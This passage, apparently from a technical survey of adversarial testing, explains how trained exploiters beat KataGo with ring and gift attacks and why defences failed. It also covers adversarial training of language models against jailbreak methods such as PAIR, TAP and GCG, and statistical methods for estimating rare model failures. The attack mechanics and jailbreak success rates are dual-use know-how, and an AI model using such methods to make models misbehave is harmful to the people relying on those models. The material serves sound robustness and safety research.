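V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average estimated result after move c, and P(c) is the probability the exploiter's network gives to c. N measures how much the search has explored from the current position, and n(c) measures how much it has explored after c. The constant α sets how strongly the search favours moves it has explored little. On the victim's turns, the exploiter runs KataGo's network and samples a move from the network's probabilities.

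Suppose a trap wins if KataGo gives the wrong reply and loses otherwise, while a quiet move wins 30% of the time. A search that assumes KataGo will give the best reply rates the trap's chance of winning at 0% and plays the quiet move. The exploiter instead uses KataGo's network to predict the reply. If the network gives the wrong reply a probability of 95%, the exploiter rates the trap's chance of winning at 95% and sets it. This prediction is exact only when KataGo plays without search. Wang and colleagues also tried simulating KataGo's search, which fixed some of the exploiter's mistakes but took far more computation.

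### The first exploit and its patch

The first exploiter won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the exploiter took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and the exploiter was ahead at that point under the computer rules in use. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

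Some observers objected that KataGo had merely passed its turn, as a human player would, in a game it would have won under human scoring. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the rules used to score the game, and that they had turned off its features for human-style play.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 of its next games. But the rule also forced KataGo to move in some positions where passing was best. A new exploiter trained against the patched program found a different and more serious failure.

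### How the ring attack works

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an opposing group by filling the last empty point that touches it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

In what Wang and colleagues call a *cyclic* attack, the exploiter first places a small group that KataGo can easily surround. KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of stones. The exploiter then slowly builds a wall around the ring, cutting it off from KataGo's other stones. KataGo could still save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere. The exploiter fills the last empty points and captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

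In one analysed game, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90% before move 10. The exploiter began its small group at move 20 and started the outer wall at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In games the exploiter won, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

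The table shows how often the exploiter beat the original, unpatched KataGo. The exploiter used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Training this exploiter took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, already won 94% of games against the patched program when it searched 4,096 positions per move. Simple scripted strategies, such as playing random moves near the edge or mirroring KataGo's moves, did badly once KataGo searched even four positions per move, so a tester who tried only those would have missed the failure.

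### Other programs and human players

The exploiter had trained only against KataGo, and its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo. It nonetheless won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

People can also use the attack. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on the online server KGS, a version of KataGo that somebody else had set up. The expert also beat that program after giving it a nine-stone head start, and beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since repeated the attack against several programs. The exploiter had therefore found a general strategy rather than one memorised sequence of moves.

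The exploiter is a poor Go player. A novice among the researchers beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on KGS it had a novice's rank. So it beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the exploiter. Czarnecki and colleagues had expected few such loops, which resemble rock-paper-scissors, at this level of play. The exploiter therefore wins through a particular weakness in KataGo, not through greater skill, and a single rating for playing strength is a poor guide to a program's worst case.

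These win rates don't measure how often KataGo would fail in ordinary use. Such rings are very rare in normal games, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness since KataGo's release in 2019. The probability of failure was close to 1 against an opponent who knew the strategy, even though it was tiny in the games people usually play.

### Does deeper search correct the mistake?

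With unlimited search, KataGo would never make a mistake. To see how much a realistic amount of search helps, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and went back to the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in eight of the ten positions.

The exploiter had also adapted to deeper search. In games against KataGo at 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves at 1,600 visits, so a search had to look further ahead to find it. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and gave it a billion visits in each. It still chose a losing move in all five. Even 10 million visits can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so no practical amount of search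 would remove the weakness.

### What causes the error?

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suspects that the network passes information around the ring but can't detect when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same empty points several times and rate the ring as much safer than it is.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this in the activations by comparing pairs of positions that differed by as little as one stone. The difference broke the ring but left the rest of the game almost unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. In layer 26 of the network, two or three channels (each holding one activation per point on the board) changed across the whole board. The same channels also differed between KataGo and a later version that had trained on rings. When the ring was already broken, moving a stone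 had no such effect.

This is good evidence that those channels respond to rings, but weaker evidence about what causes the failure, because the trained and untrained networks already began to differ clearly around layer 21. Changing the channels directly and checking whether KataGo then saves its stones would be a stronger test, and Wang and colleagues suggest such interventions as a next step. As in many of the cases above, the researchers knew about the failure before they examined the model's internals.

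An attacker could also use measurements of the model's internal activations. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests a model trained to continue sequences of chess moves. One attacker plays the legal move after which the model is most likely to reply with an illegal one. Another uses a *probe*, a small program that reads the board position from the model's activations, and plays the move that makes this reading least accurate. The second attack relies on the hypothesis that the model uses its internal picture of the board to choose moves.

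### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers began training it against the ring attack in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defence and two of their own. They trained a new exploiter against each defended program, much as researchers design a new adaptive attack for each image-classifier defence.

For KataGo's official defence, Wu built example positions with rings in different situations, and 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from them. That share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original exploiter won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo, even though that version used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the exploiter further, it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

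KataGo had received more than twice as much of this training by December 2023, but Tseng and colleagues still found two ways to beat it, another ring attack and a new kind of attack called the *gift attack*. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly places two stones where the exploiter can capture them, and then needs to capture a stone in return. The exploiter has arranged the board so that this recapture would recreate an earlier position, which Go forbids. The exploiter can then revive a group that had seemed lost. KataGo's network receives an input that marks these forbidden moves, so the mistake doesn't come from missing information.

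Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. By May 2024, the gift exploiter's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the ring exploiter's rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. A new ring exploiter then won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest exploiter and the rest against itself. The researchers then froze the victim and trained the exploiter to beat it again. Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the exploiter it had trained on, and it could still beat the earlier exploiters. After the ninth round of defence, one more round of attack produced an exploiter that beat the final victim and all the earlier ones.

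The defended network also lost some strength in normal play. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the longer version of the study, reports that the original KataGo network beat the defended one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

The third defence was a different kind of network. Most strong Go programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached top human level at 32,768 visits. The original exploiter, without further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained exploiter won 78% at 65,536 visits.

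The convolutional design therefore can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely explanation, since an agent that plays only against itself may learn a way of judging groups that its opponent never tests. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

The table lists the main results. The last column is the total computation used to train the exploiter, including any earlier exploiters it was built from, divided by the total used to train the victim.

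| Victim | Exploiter | Victim's visits | Exploiter's win rate | Attack compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
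| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last exploiter in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Last exploiter in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained exploiter | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

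The original attack is listed here at 10% rather than 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. They also report a 90% win rate for the last exploiter in the nine-round series, but do not say how much the victim searched. The figures for 4,096 and 65,536 visits are more informative because the victim is much stronger at those search levels.

The 467% figure for the transformer mostly reflects a small victim and an exploiter that had inherited a lot of training, rather than a successful defence. Retraining the exploiter took about 409 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), compared with 563 to train the victim.

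### Did the attacks become more expensive?

A defence can be useful without stopping every attack if it makes attacks take too much computation to find. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring this by the least training computation that an exploiter needs, as a share of the victim's. The natural ceiling is 100%, because an identical copy of the victim would use that much and win half of its games. An exploiter that wins more than half of its games with 10% or 20% therefore does better than a copy with far less training computation.

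Some evidence suggests that attacks came to require more compute. When Wang and colleagues retrained their exploiter against the May 2023 network, its win rate rose much more slowly than it had against the undefended one. They roughly extrapolated that it would need about 10,000 GPU-days to reach a 90% win rate at 4,096 visits, whereas the original exploiter had needed 2,223 in total. The nine-round defence also held up fairly well against new exploiters when it could search deeply. The separately trained exploiter that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and another new exploiter's win rate fell from 91% to 5%.

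But the compute needed for a successful attack didn't rise steadily. The new exploiter that beat the May 2024 network needed only 293 GPU-days of extra training, although that network had trained on more ring positions than any earlier one. An attacker who starts from an old exploiter needs compute only for the changes. At low search, the separately trained exploiter also learned to beat the nine-round victim sooner than the original exploiter had learned to beat undefended KataGo.

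A stalled attack is also weak evidence that a victim is safe. The original exploiter made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. In the nine-round experiment, the exploiters from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against victims that used 16 visits or more. A developer who stopped after round eight might have concluded that the defence was working. The exploiter from round nine beat those same victims even at 4,096 visits, so they were already vulnerable when the earlier attacks failed.

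The defender needs much more compute to find attacks than to learn to resist them. Over nine rounds, training the exploiters took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days needed to train the victims. Faster methods of finding failures would help, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one that searches for hard starting situations instead of training an opponent.

All three defences failed by a human standard. Tseng and colleagues note that an amateur could almost always avoid the blunders, and an expert could carry out several of the attacks by hand. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, when KataGo was starting to release larger networks, so the attacks' win rates may not hold against later versions.

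### Does the training generalise to new attacks?

Training protected KataGo against attacks it had already faced and earlier versions of them, but not reliably against new variations. A person would see the ring attacks in all nine rounds as the same trick. The exploiters beat a victim that had trained on many other rings by changing the size and place of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. The victims seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning that rings in general can be captured.

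The exploiters were also specialised to the version they trained against. After Wang and colleagues retrained their exploiter against the May 2023 network, its win rate against the original KataGo dropped from 97.3% to 55.8%. Testers therefore have to attack the version that people will use.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that developers could improve generalisation by training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks, or by replacing self-play with a population of different agents, as AlphaStar did. Developers could also let the victim keep learning during use, so that an exploiter no longer faces a fixed target. Tseng and colleagues didn't test these ideas. In 2024, another group built a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer that was more robust to ring positions but still vulnerable.

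Researchers have also trained attacker and defender language models together. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) measures how often attacks get a model to produce harmful answers before and after such training. The success rate of PAIR, an automated method that writes readable prompts, fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. The rate for TAP, a similar method, fell from 48.8% to 10.0%. The rate for GCG, which searches for effective prompts whether or not they are readable, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%.

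The training helped against attack methods from outside the game, but it helped least against the one that differed most from the readable attacks it was meant to stop. These results are only loosely comparable to those from Go, where researchers trained each new exploiter against the finished defence for hundreds or thousands of GPU-days. A language model that resists established attacks might still fail against an attacker trained on it with that much compute.

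### Exploiters in cooperative games

In Go, an exploiter that lowers the victim's score raises its own. In a cooperative game, both players share one score, so an agent trained to lower its partner's score can do so by refusing to cooperate. In Overcooked, where two cooks prepare dishes together in a small kitchen, some agents trained to do badly with unfamiliar partners stood in front of the plates, so nobody could serve a meal. Researchers learn nothing about the partner from this self-sabotage, because no partner could have done well.

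Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, require the exploiter to be *rational*. Its strategy must be a best response to at least one strategy that a partner could play. If O(σ) measures how well strategy σ exposes the victim, the problem becomes

maximise O(σ), subject to σ being a best response to some π′

In a small game like one in the paper, the victim chooses A or B, and its partner chooses C, D or E. The pair scores 1 for A with C or B with D, 0 for A with D or B with C, and −1 whenever the partner chooses E. If the victim always plays A, an unrestricted exploiter chooses E, and the victim can do nothing about it. A rational exploiter can't choose E, because E is never a best response. It chooses D instead, which would be the best response to a victim that played B. The pair then scores 0, which shows that the victim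 depends on its partner choosing C. If the victim learns to play A and B equally often, it averages at least 0.5 with any rational partner.

This requirement makes no difference in a zero-sum game such as Go, because the strategy that hurts the victim most is also a best response to the victim.

Checking every possible partner is impossible in a larger game, so Lauffer and colleagues add a third agent, the *manipulator*. The exploiter trains only to score well with the manipulator, which keeps it cooperative. The manipulator trains to play in such a way that whatever the exploiter learns from it works badly with the victim. With step sizes left out, one round of training is

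θ′ = θ + ∇U(θ, m), then m ← m + ∇O(θ′)

Here θ is the exploiter's weights and m is the manipulator's. U is their shared score, and O is the negative of the exploiter's score with the victim. The first gradient is with respect to θ. The second is with respect to m, and it works because m affects θ′, the exploiter's weights after its next learning step. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

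In one Overcooked kitchen, a victim trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a rational exploiter. The victim had learned to move around its partner clockwise. The exploiter moved counterclockwise, which is just as sensible, and the two blocked each other. This weakness came from the victim's self-play, not from the kitchen itself. Agents that Lauffer and colleagues trained with their method scored 240 with one another in the same kitchen, even though the training rewarded them for being incompatible.

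They also tested victims in a simpler game. Its two players can't see each other, and they score by collecting coins of the same colour. The table gives each victim's average score with three kinds of exploiter. The *regret* exploiter looks for behaviour that works well with some other partner but badly with the victim.

| How the victim trained | Score in training | Unrestricted exploiter | Rational exploiter | Rational regret exploiter |
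|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against rational exploiters | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against rational regret exploiters | 0.93 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted exploiter reduced every score to zero by collecting no coins, so its results didn't distinguish good victims from bad ones. The ordinary rational exploiter found almost no failures in the self-play victim, but that victim scored only 0.16 with the regret exploiter. Training against either kind of rational exploiter raised that score substantially. A rational exploiter only has to work well with some conceivable partner, who may behave unlike anyone the victim will ever meet. Its success shows that a reasonable teammate could make the victim fail, but not how many real teammates would.

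## How can the probability of a very rare failing input be estimated?

An exploiter or a gradient attack can show that a model fails, but not how often it would fail on inputs drawn from a stated distribution D. Plain sampling can estimate that probability, p, only when failures are fairly common, because estimating a very small p takes too many runs.

Two older statistical methods can need far fewer runs. *Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. *Multilevel splitting* breaks a very rare event into a series of steps that are each fairly likely.

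### Importance sampling

Let D(x) be the probability of input x under the stated distribution, and let Q(x) be its probability under a second distribution that the tester chooses, called the *proposal*. Let F(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The tester draws n inputs from Q and calculates

p̂ = (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) · D(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

The ratio D(x)/Q(x) is the input's *weight*. If Q makes an input 1,000 times as likely as D does, each failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate p̂ is correct on average if Q gives a nonzero probability to every failing input that D can produce.

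Suppose a model reads six-digit codes. Under D every digit is equally likely, and the model fails only on 777777, so p is one in a million. The tester suspects that sevens cause trouble. At each position, the proposal picks 7 with probability 0.7 and each other digit with probability 1/30. It therefore produces 777777 with probability 0.7⁶, or about 11.8%, and the weight of that code is 0.000001/0.118, or about 8.5 × 10⁻⁶. In 1,000 draws the tester expects about 118 failures, which gives

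p̂ = 118 × 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000 ≈ 1 × 10⁻⁶

The standard error is about 9% of p. Plain sampling would need about 133 million runs to match it.

Now suppose the model fails only on 222222. The same proposal produces that code once in 729 million draws, so 1,000 draws almost certainly contain no failures and the estimate is zero. If the code does appear once, its weight is 729 and the estimate is 73%. The average estimate over all possible experiments is still exactly one in a million, but no single experiment gives a value close to that.

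A partly wrong proposal can be harder to notice. If the model fails on both 777777 and 222222 but the proposal almost never samples one of them, the tester gets an estimate of about one in a million, which is half the true value. Repeating the experiment gives nearly the same answer, and the small standard error makes the estimate look reliable.

A proposal therefore has to come from a method of finding failures. Wu and Hilton point out that any search method can supply a proposal, as long as the tester can calculate the weights. This excludes people who write attacks by hand, since nobody can calculate how likely they were to write a particular prompt.

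### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to causing a failure. In the code example, let the score be the number of sevens at the start of the code. The tester draws 1,000 random codes, and about 100 of them begin with 7. The tester keeps those, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and redraws the other five digits of each copy. About 100 of the new codes begin with 77. After six such steps, the estimate is

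0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

This takes 6,000 runs. If the codes at each step are independent, the standard error is about 23% of p, and plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to match that error. The tester also gets examples of the failure.

The method dates from 1951. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks, including image classifiers. They define a score s(x) so that x is a failure whenever s(x) is at least 0. For a photograph of a cat, s(x) is the classifier's highest score for any other label minus its score for "cat". The distribution D might draw every allowed change to the photograph with equal probability. If L₁, L₂ and so on are rising thresholds that end at 0, and L₀ is low enough to include every input, then

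p = P(s ≥ L₁ | s ≥ L₀) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L₍K−1₎)

The program chooses each threshold as it runs, by sorting the current images by score and setting the threshold so that a fixed share of them, such as a tenth, lies above it. It then copies the images above the threshold and changes each copy at random in many small steps. It rejects any step that takes an image back below the threshold, and accepts the others at rates that keep the images distributed as in D, restricted to scores above the threshold. With too few steps, the copies stay too similar and the next fraction is unreliable.

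Webb and colleagues preferred splitting to importance sampling because importance sampling works poorly on inputs with many parts. The weights multiply across the parts, so if a proposal makes each of 1,000 pixel values 10% more likely than D does, the whole image becomes about 10⁴¹ times as likely, and a few unusual samples can dominate the estimate.

They also argued that p is often more useful than the yes-or-no answer from a formal proof. A network that recognises objects in front of a car will almost certainly fail on some input, so a proof attempt would end with "not safe" and give the manufacturer no idea how unsafe. Some level of risk is acceptable in most applications, so it is enough to show that p is below that level.

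If no allowed input fails, the thresholds approach 0 without reaching it, and the program never stops. Webb and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability and stop once the running product falls below it. The program then returns zero, which means only that its estimate would have been below the minimum.

Splitting depends on its score just as importance sampling depends on its proposal. If the score in the code example stayed at 0 until all six digits were right, the first 1,000 codes would all tie and the tester would have no basis for choosing which to keep. If the model also failed on 222222, the first step would probably discard every code that begins with 2, and the final estimate would miss that failure.

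### A test with known answers

To check the accuracy of such estimates, researchers need rare events with known probabilities. Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), created a set of these using three small language models with one, two and four layers. In each event, the model's most likely next token was a chosen target. They ran each model on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each of eight distributions and used the results as the true probabilities.

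For most combinations of model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,536 (2¹⁶) times. Even the most common targets would turn up less than once, on average, in that many random inputs.

The inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long. One distribution produced strings of hexadecimal characters, and others produced English words, Spanish tokens or pieces of Python code. Inputs from another began with "He screamed" or "She screamed" and continued with capital letters and punctuation. In all eight distributions, the random tokens were independent, so the English inputs were strings of common words without grammar.

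Wu and Hilton tested two importance samplers. The simpler one, ITGIS, adjusts the probability of each token at each position separately:

Qᵢ(x) ∝ Dᵢ(x) · exp(sᵢ(x)/T)

Here sᵢ(x) is the average gradient of the target's score with respect to putting token x at position i. Attacks on language models use the same gradients to shortlist replacement tokens. Lowering the *temperature* T makes the proposal favour helpful tokens more strongly. The odds of a token with s = 2 over one with s = 0 are multiplied by about 7.4 at T = 1 and by about 55 at T = 0.5. The program starts with D as the proposal. It then draws 256 inputs, measures the gradients and updates the proposal, and repeats these steps 256 times.

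Because ITGIS treats each position separately, it can't represent a failure that depends on a combination, such as the last two tokens being the same. The other sampler, MHIS, scores the whole input:

Q(x) ∝ D(x) · exp(M(x)/T)

M(x) is the model's score for the target token. Nobody can sample directly from Q, so the program takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the new input so that over time it visits inputs in proportion to Q. It discards the first third of the walk because those inputs still depend on the starting point. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from GCG, a gradient-based search for prompts that make a model misbehave.

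### Turning n activations into n² synthetic ones

Both samplers return zero unless they find inputs that produce the target token. Wu and Hilton's third method, *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), doesn't need to find any. It runs the model on n random inputs and records the activations just before the model outputs a token. It splits each activation into two parts, a and b, and combines every a with every b. This makes n² synthetic activations, and QLD's estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token.

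For example, suppose the target appears only when a and b are both unusually high, and each is high on one input in 1,000. If they are independent, both are high once in a million inputs. Among 10,000 random inputs, about ten should have a high a and ten a high b, but probably none will have both. Pairing every a with every b gives 100 million pairs, of which 10 × 10 = 100 have both values high, or one in a million. With the actual limit of 65,536 inputs, QLD can form about 4.3 billion pairs, enough to estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁹.

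How much QLD improves on plain sampling depends on how evenly the two parts, a and b, contribute to the event. If they contribute equally and are normally distributed, QLD needs roughly 1/√p inputs, or about 32,000 for an event with probability 10⁻⁹. If the event depends on a alone, combining it with different values of b doesn't help, and QLD needs about 1/p inputs, the same as plain sampling. QLD therefore takes a from a single direction that strongly affects the target. To choose this direction, it rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then finds the smallest change to the average activation that would produce the target and uses the direction of that change.

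The estimate is also wrong if a and b are not independent. If a is never high when b is high, the true probability in the example is zero, but QLD's estimate is still one in a million. If both tend to be high on the same inputs, the estimate is too low. The rescaling makes a and b uncorrelated, which removes any linear relationship between them, but they can still tend to take extreme values together, and the probability of a rare event depends on those extreme values.

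### Which method came closest?

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate p̂ against the true probability p with the *Itakura–Saito loss*:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of p to p̂, so a tenfold overestimate gives a loss of 1.4 and a tenfold underestimate gives 6.7, whether p is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵. The loss is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's actual estimate gives the lowest loss on average.

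An estimate of zero would have infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every estimate x to axᶜ + b, which turns zero into the small number b. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and distribution to minimize the loss. To avoid overfitting, they scored each token with values of a, b and c fitted without that token. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
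|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS (separate token positions) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS (random walk) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Bell curve fitted to the target's margin | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

The importance samplers performed best at every model size. MHIS overtook ITGIS as the models grew, which Wu and Hilton suggest is because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. The ranking varied between distributions, though, and on the Spanish tokens QLD beat MHIS for all three models.

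Even the best of these estimates were rough. An estimator would get a loss of 1.48, the lowest average for the four-layer model, if every probability it gave were about 11 times too high or about 3.8 times too low.

When Wu and Hilton ran QLD with many more samples, its loss fell but levelled off above that of the importance samplers. An uneven split between a and b would matter less as the number of samples grew, so they concluded that the remaining error came from assuming independence. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that more advanced samplers existed and might have done better than ITGIS and MHIS. The researchers left them out because they were more interested in methods like QLD, which might work when a failing input is too hard to find.

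### Splitting activations instead of text

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu published *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, which uses the same models, distributions and target probabilities. They also found an error in the public code for QLD, and fixing it improved QLD's results, so Wu and Hilton's table probably makes QLD look somewhat worse than it is. Wu and Hilton had noticed some minor bugs in the same routine but hadn't expected them to affect the results.

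Parulekar and Liu's method, GA-AMLS, applies multilevel splitting to activations rather than prompts. Splitting needs small steps, and replacing a word in a prompt is often a large step, whereas activations can change by any amount. The method records the final-layer activations from 65,536 random inputs and fits a simple probability distribution to them. It then moves 2,000 points through activation space, keeping and copying those with the highest scores. The score is the target token's lead over the most likely other token, so it reaches 0 when the two are equally likely.

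The method thus assumes a particular shape for the distribution of activations, whereas QLD assumes that two parts of each activation are independent. The assumed shape matters most far from the average, where the rare events are. Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs. When they assumed a bell curve, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. The share was 8% with their usual choice, a distribution that produces extreme values more often, and zero with a distribution that has even heavier tails. The choice made little difference on two other input distributions, so a tester couldn't have known from those how much it would matter for hexadecimal inputs.

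Their usual choice also treats the coordinates of the rescaled activations as independent, so the method still partly relies on that assumption. Letting extreme values occur together removed the remaining large underestimates in the hexadecimal test. Parulekar and Liu also checked whether the random steps had mixed the points well enough and found no sign that poor mixing caused the worst errors.

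The method may also reach some activations that no text produces, so an estimate could include failures that no prompt can cause. The method takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each token, and three to seven times as long as the importance samplers.

### The best method depends on the cost of underestimating

Parulekar and Liu object to the adjustment that Wu and Hilton applied before scoring. Choosing a, b and c requires the true probabilities, and a tester who knew those wouldn't need an estimate. They propose a loss that stays finite when p̂ is zero:

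loss = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂

The small number ε limits the penalty for an estimate of zero. The exponent α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. At α = 1.5, a tenfold error produces about the same loss in either direction. At α = 2, with ε set to 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss, and a tenfold underestimate produces almost five times the loss of a tenfold overestimate. Parulekar and Liu then weight the results so that equal relative errors count about equally, however rare the event. The table shows average losses, which are comparable only within a row.

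| Model and α | GA-AMLS | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, α = 1.5 | 17 | 67 | 225 | 456 |
| Two layers, α = 1.5 | 51 | 54 | 443 | 453 |
| Four layers, α = 1.5 | 28 | 47 | 707 | 380 |
| One layer, α = 2 | 670 | 8 | 84,000 | 312,000 |
| Two layers, α = 2 | 20,500 | 2,017 | 338,000 | 285,000 |
| Four layers, α = 2 | 4,547 | 857 | 538,000 | 279,000 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized about equally, GA-AMLS performs best on two models and roughly ties with QLD on the third. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD performs best on all three. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, so it avoids the largest penalties. GA-AMLS is closer to the true probability on average, but its errors vary more from token to token and include some severe underestimates.

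A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release has good reason to worry more about underestimates than overestimates, and so might choose QLD. But QLD's tendency to overestimate is a side effect of a wrong assumption, and nobody has shown that this tendency would persist in larger models. A tester could also multiply the GA-AMLS estimates by a safety factor, although the factor would have to be very large to cover the worst errors.

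The importance samplers, which came first in Wu and Hilton's ranking, come last here, probably because they often return zero for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton's adjustment replaced each zero with a reasonable small number, while the new loss penalizes zeros heavily. Neither treatment quite matches practice, because a tester who sees no failures wouldn't have the information to make the adjustment, but wouldn't report that failure was impossible either. The penalty also depends on ε, and the importance samplers' position relative to the other methods changed at the largest values that Parulekar and Liu tried.

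The true probabilities in this test are themselves estimates. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ should occur only about four times in 2³² inputs, so its measured probability has a standard error of 48%. At 10⁻⁸ the standard error is 15%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the least certain targets, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5, particularly on the two-layer model. It kept its advantage when they gave extra weight to the rarest of the remaining targets. The evidence therefore supports using GA-AMLS for the rarest events when overestimates and underestimates are about equally bad, but not in general.

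### Estimates from outputs alone

QLD and GA-AMLS need a model's activations, and the two importance samplers need its gradients. Outside testers often have neither. RareTrap, the method that Eshra and colleagues used to estimate how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers, needs only prompts and responses. It also uses multilevel splitting, with the length or repetitiveness of the answer as the score.

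Splitting requires a way to make small random changes to a prompt and a rule for how likely each prompt is. RareTrap gets both from a second model, the *surrogate*. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers from normal distributions and turns them into 40 points in the surrogate's token embedding space. It then replaces each point with the nearest token and joins the tokens into a prompt. A small change to the 200 numbers changes only some of the tokens. The target model receives only the finished text, so it can be a commercial model accessed over the internet.

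RareTrap first tries 200 prompts and stops if at least 20 cause the failure, since plain sampling then works well enough. Otherwise it extends the sample to 1,000, keeps the 100 prompts with the highest scores and uses them to generate 900 more. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the highest-scoring tenth of the first 1,000 answers had at least 878 tokens. The threshold for the next tenth was 1,719 tokens, and the one after that was 8,118. Of the answers in the final group, 33.5% reached 20,000 tokens, which Eshra and colleagues counted as a failure. The estimate is therefore

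0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about one prompt in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs. Plain sampling with the same number of runs would be expected to find about one failure, too few for a useful estimate.

The next table gives the estimated probability that an answer is at least 20,000 tokens long. For open models, Eshra and colleagues could use the target itself as the surrogate. They also used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, as a surrogate for every target.

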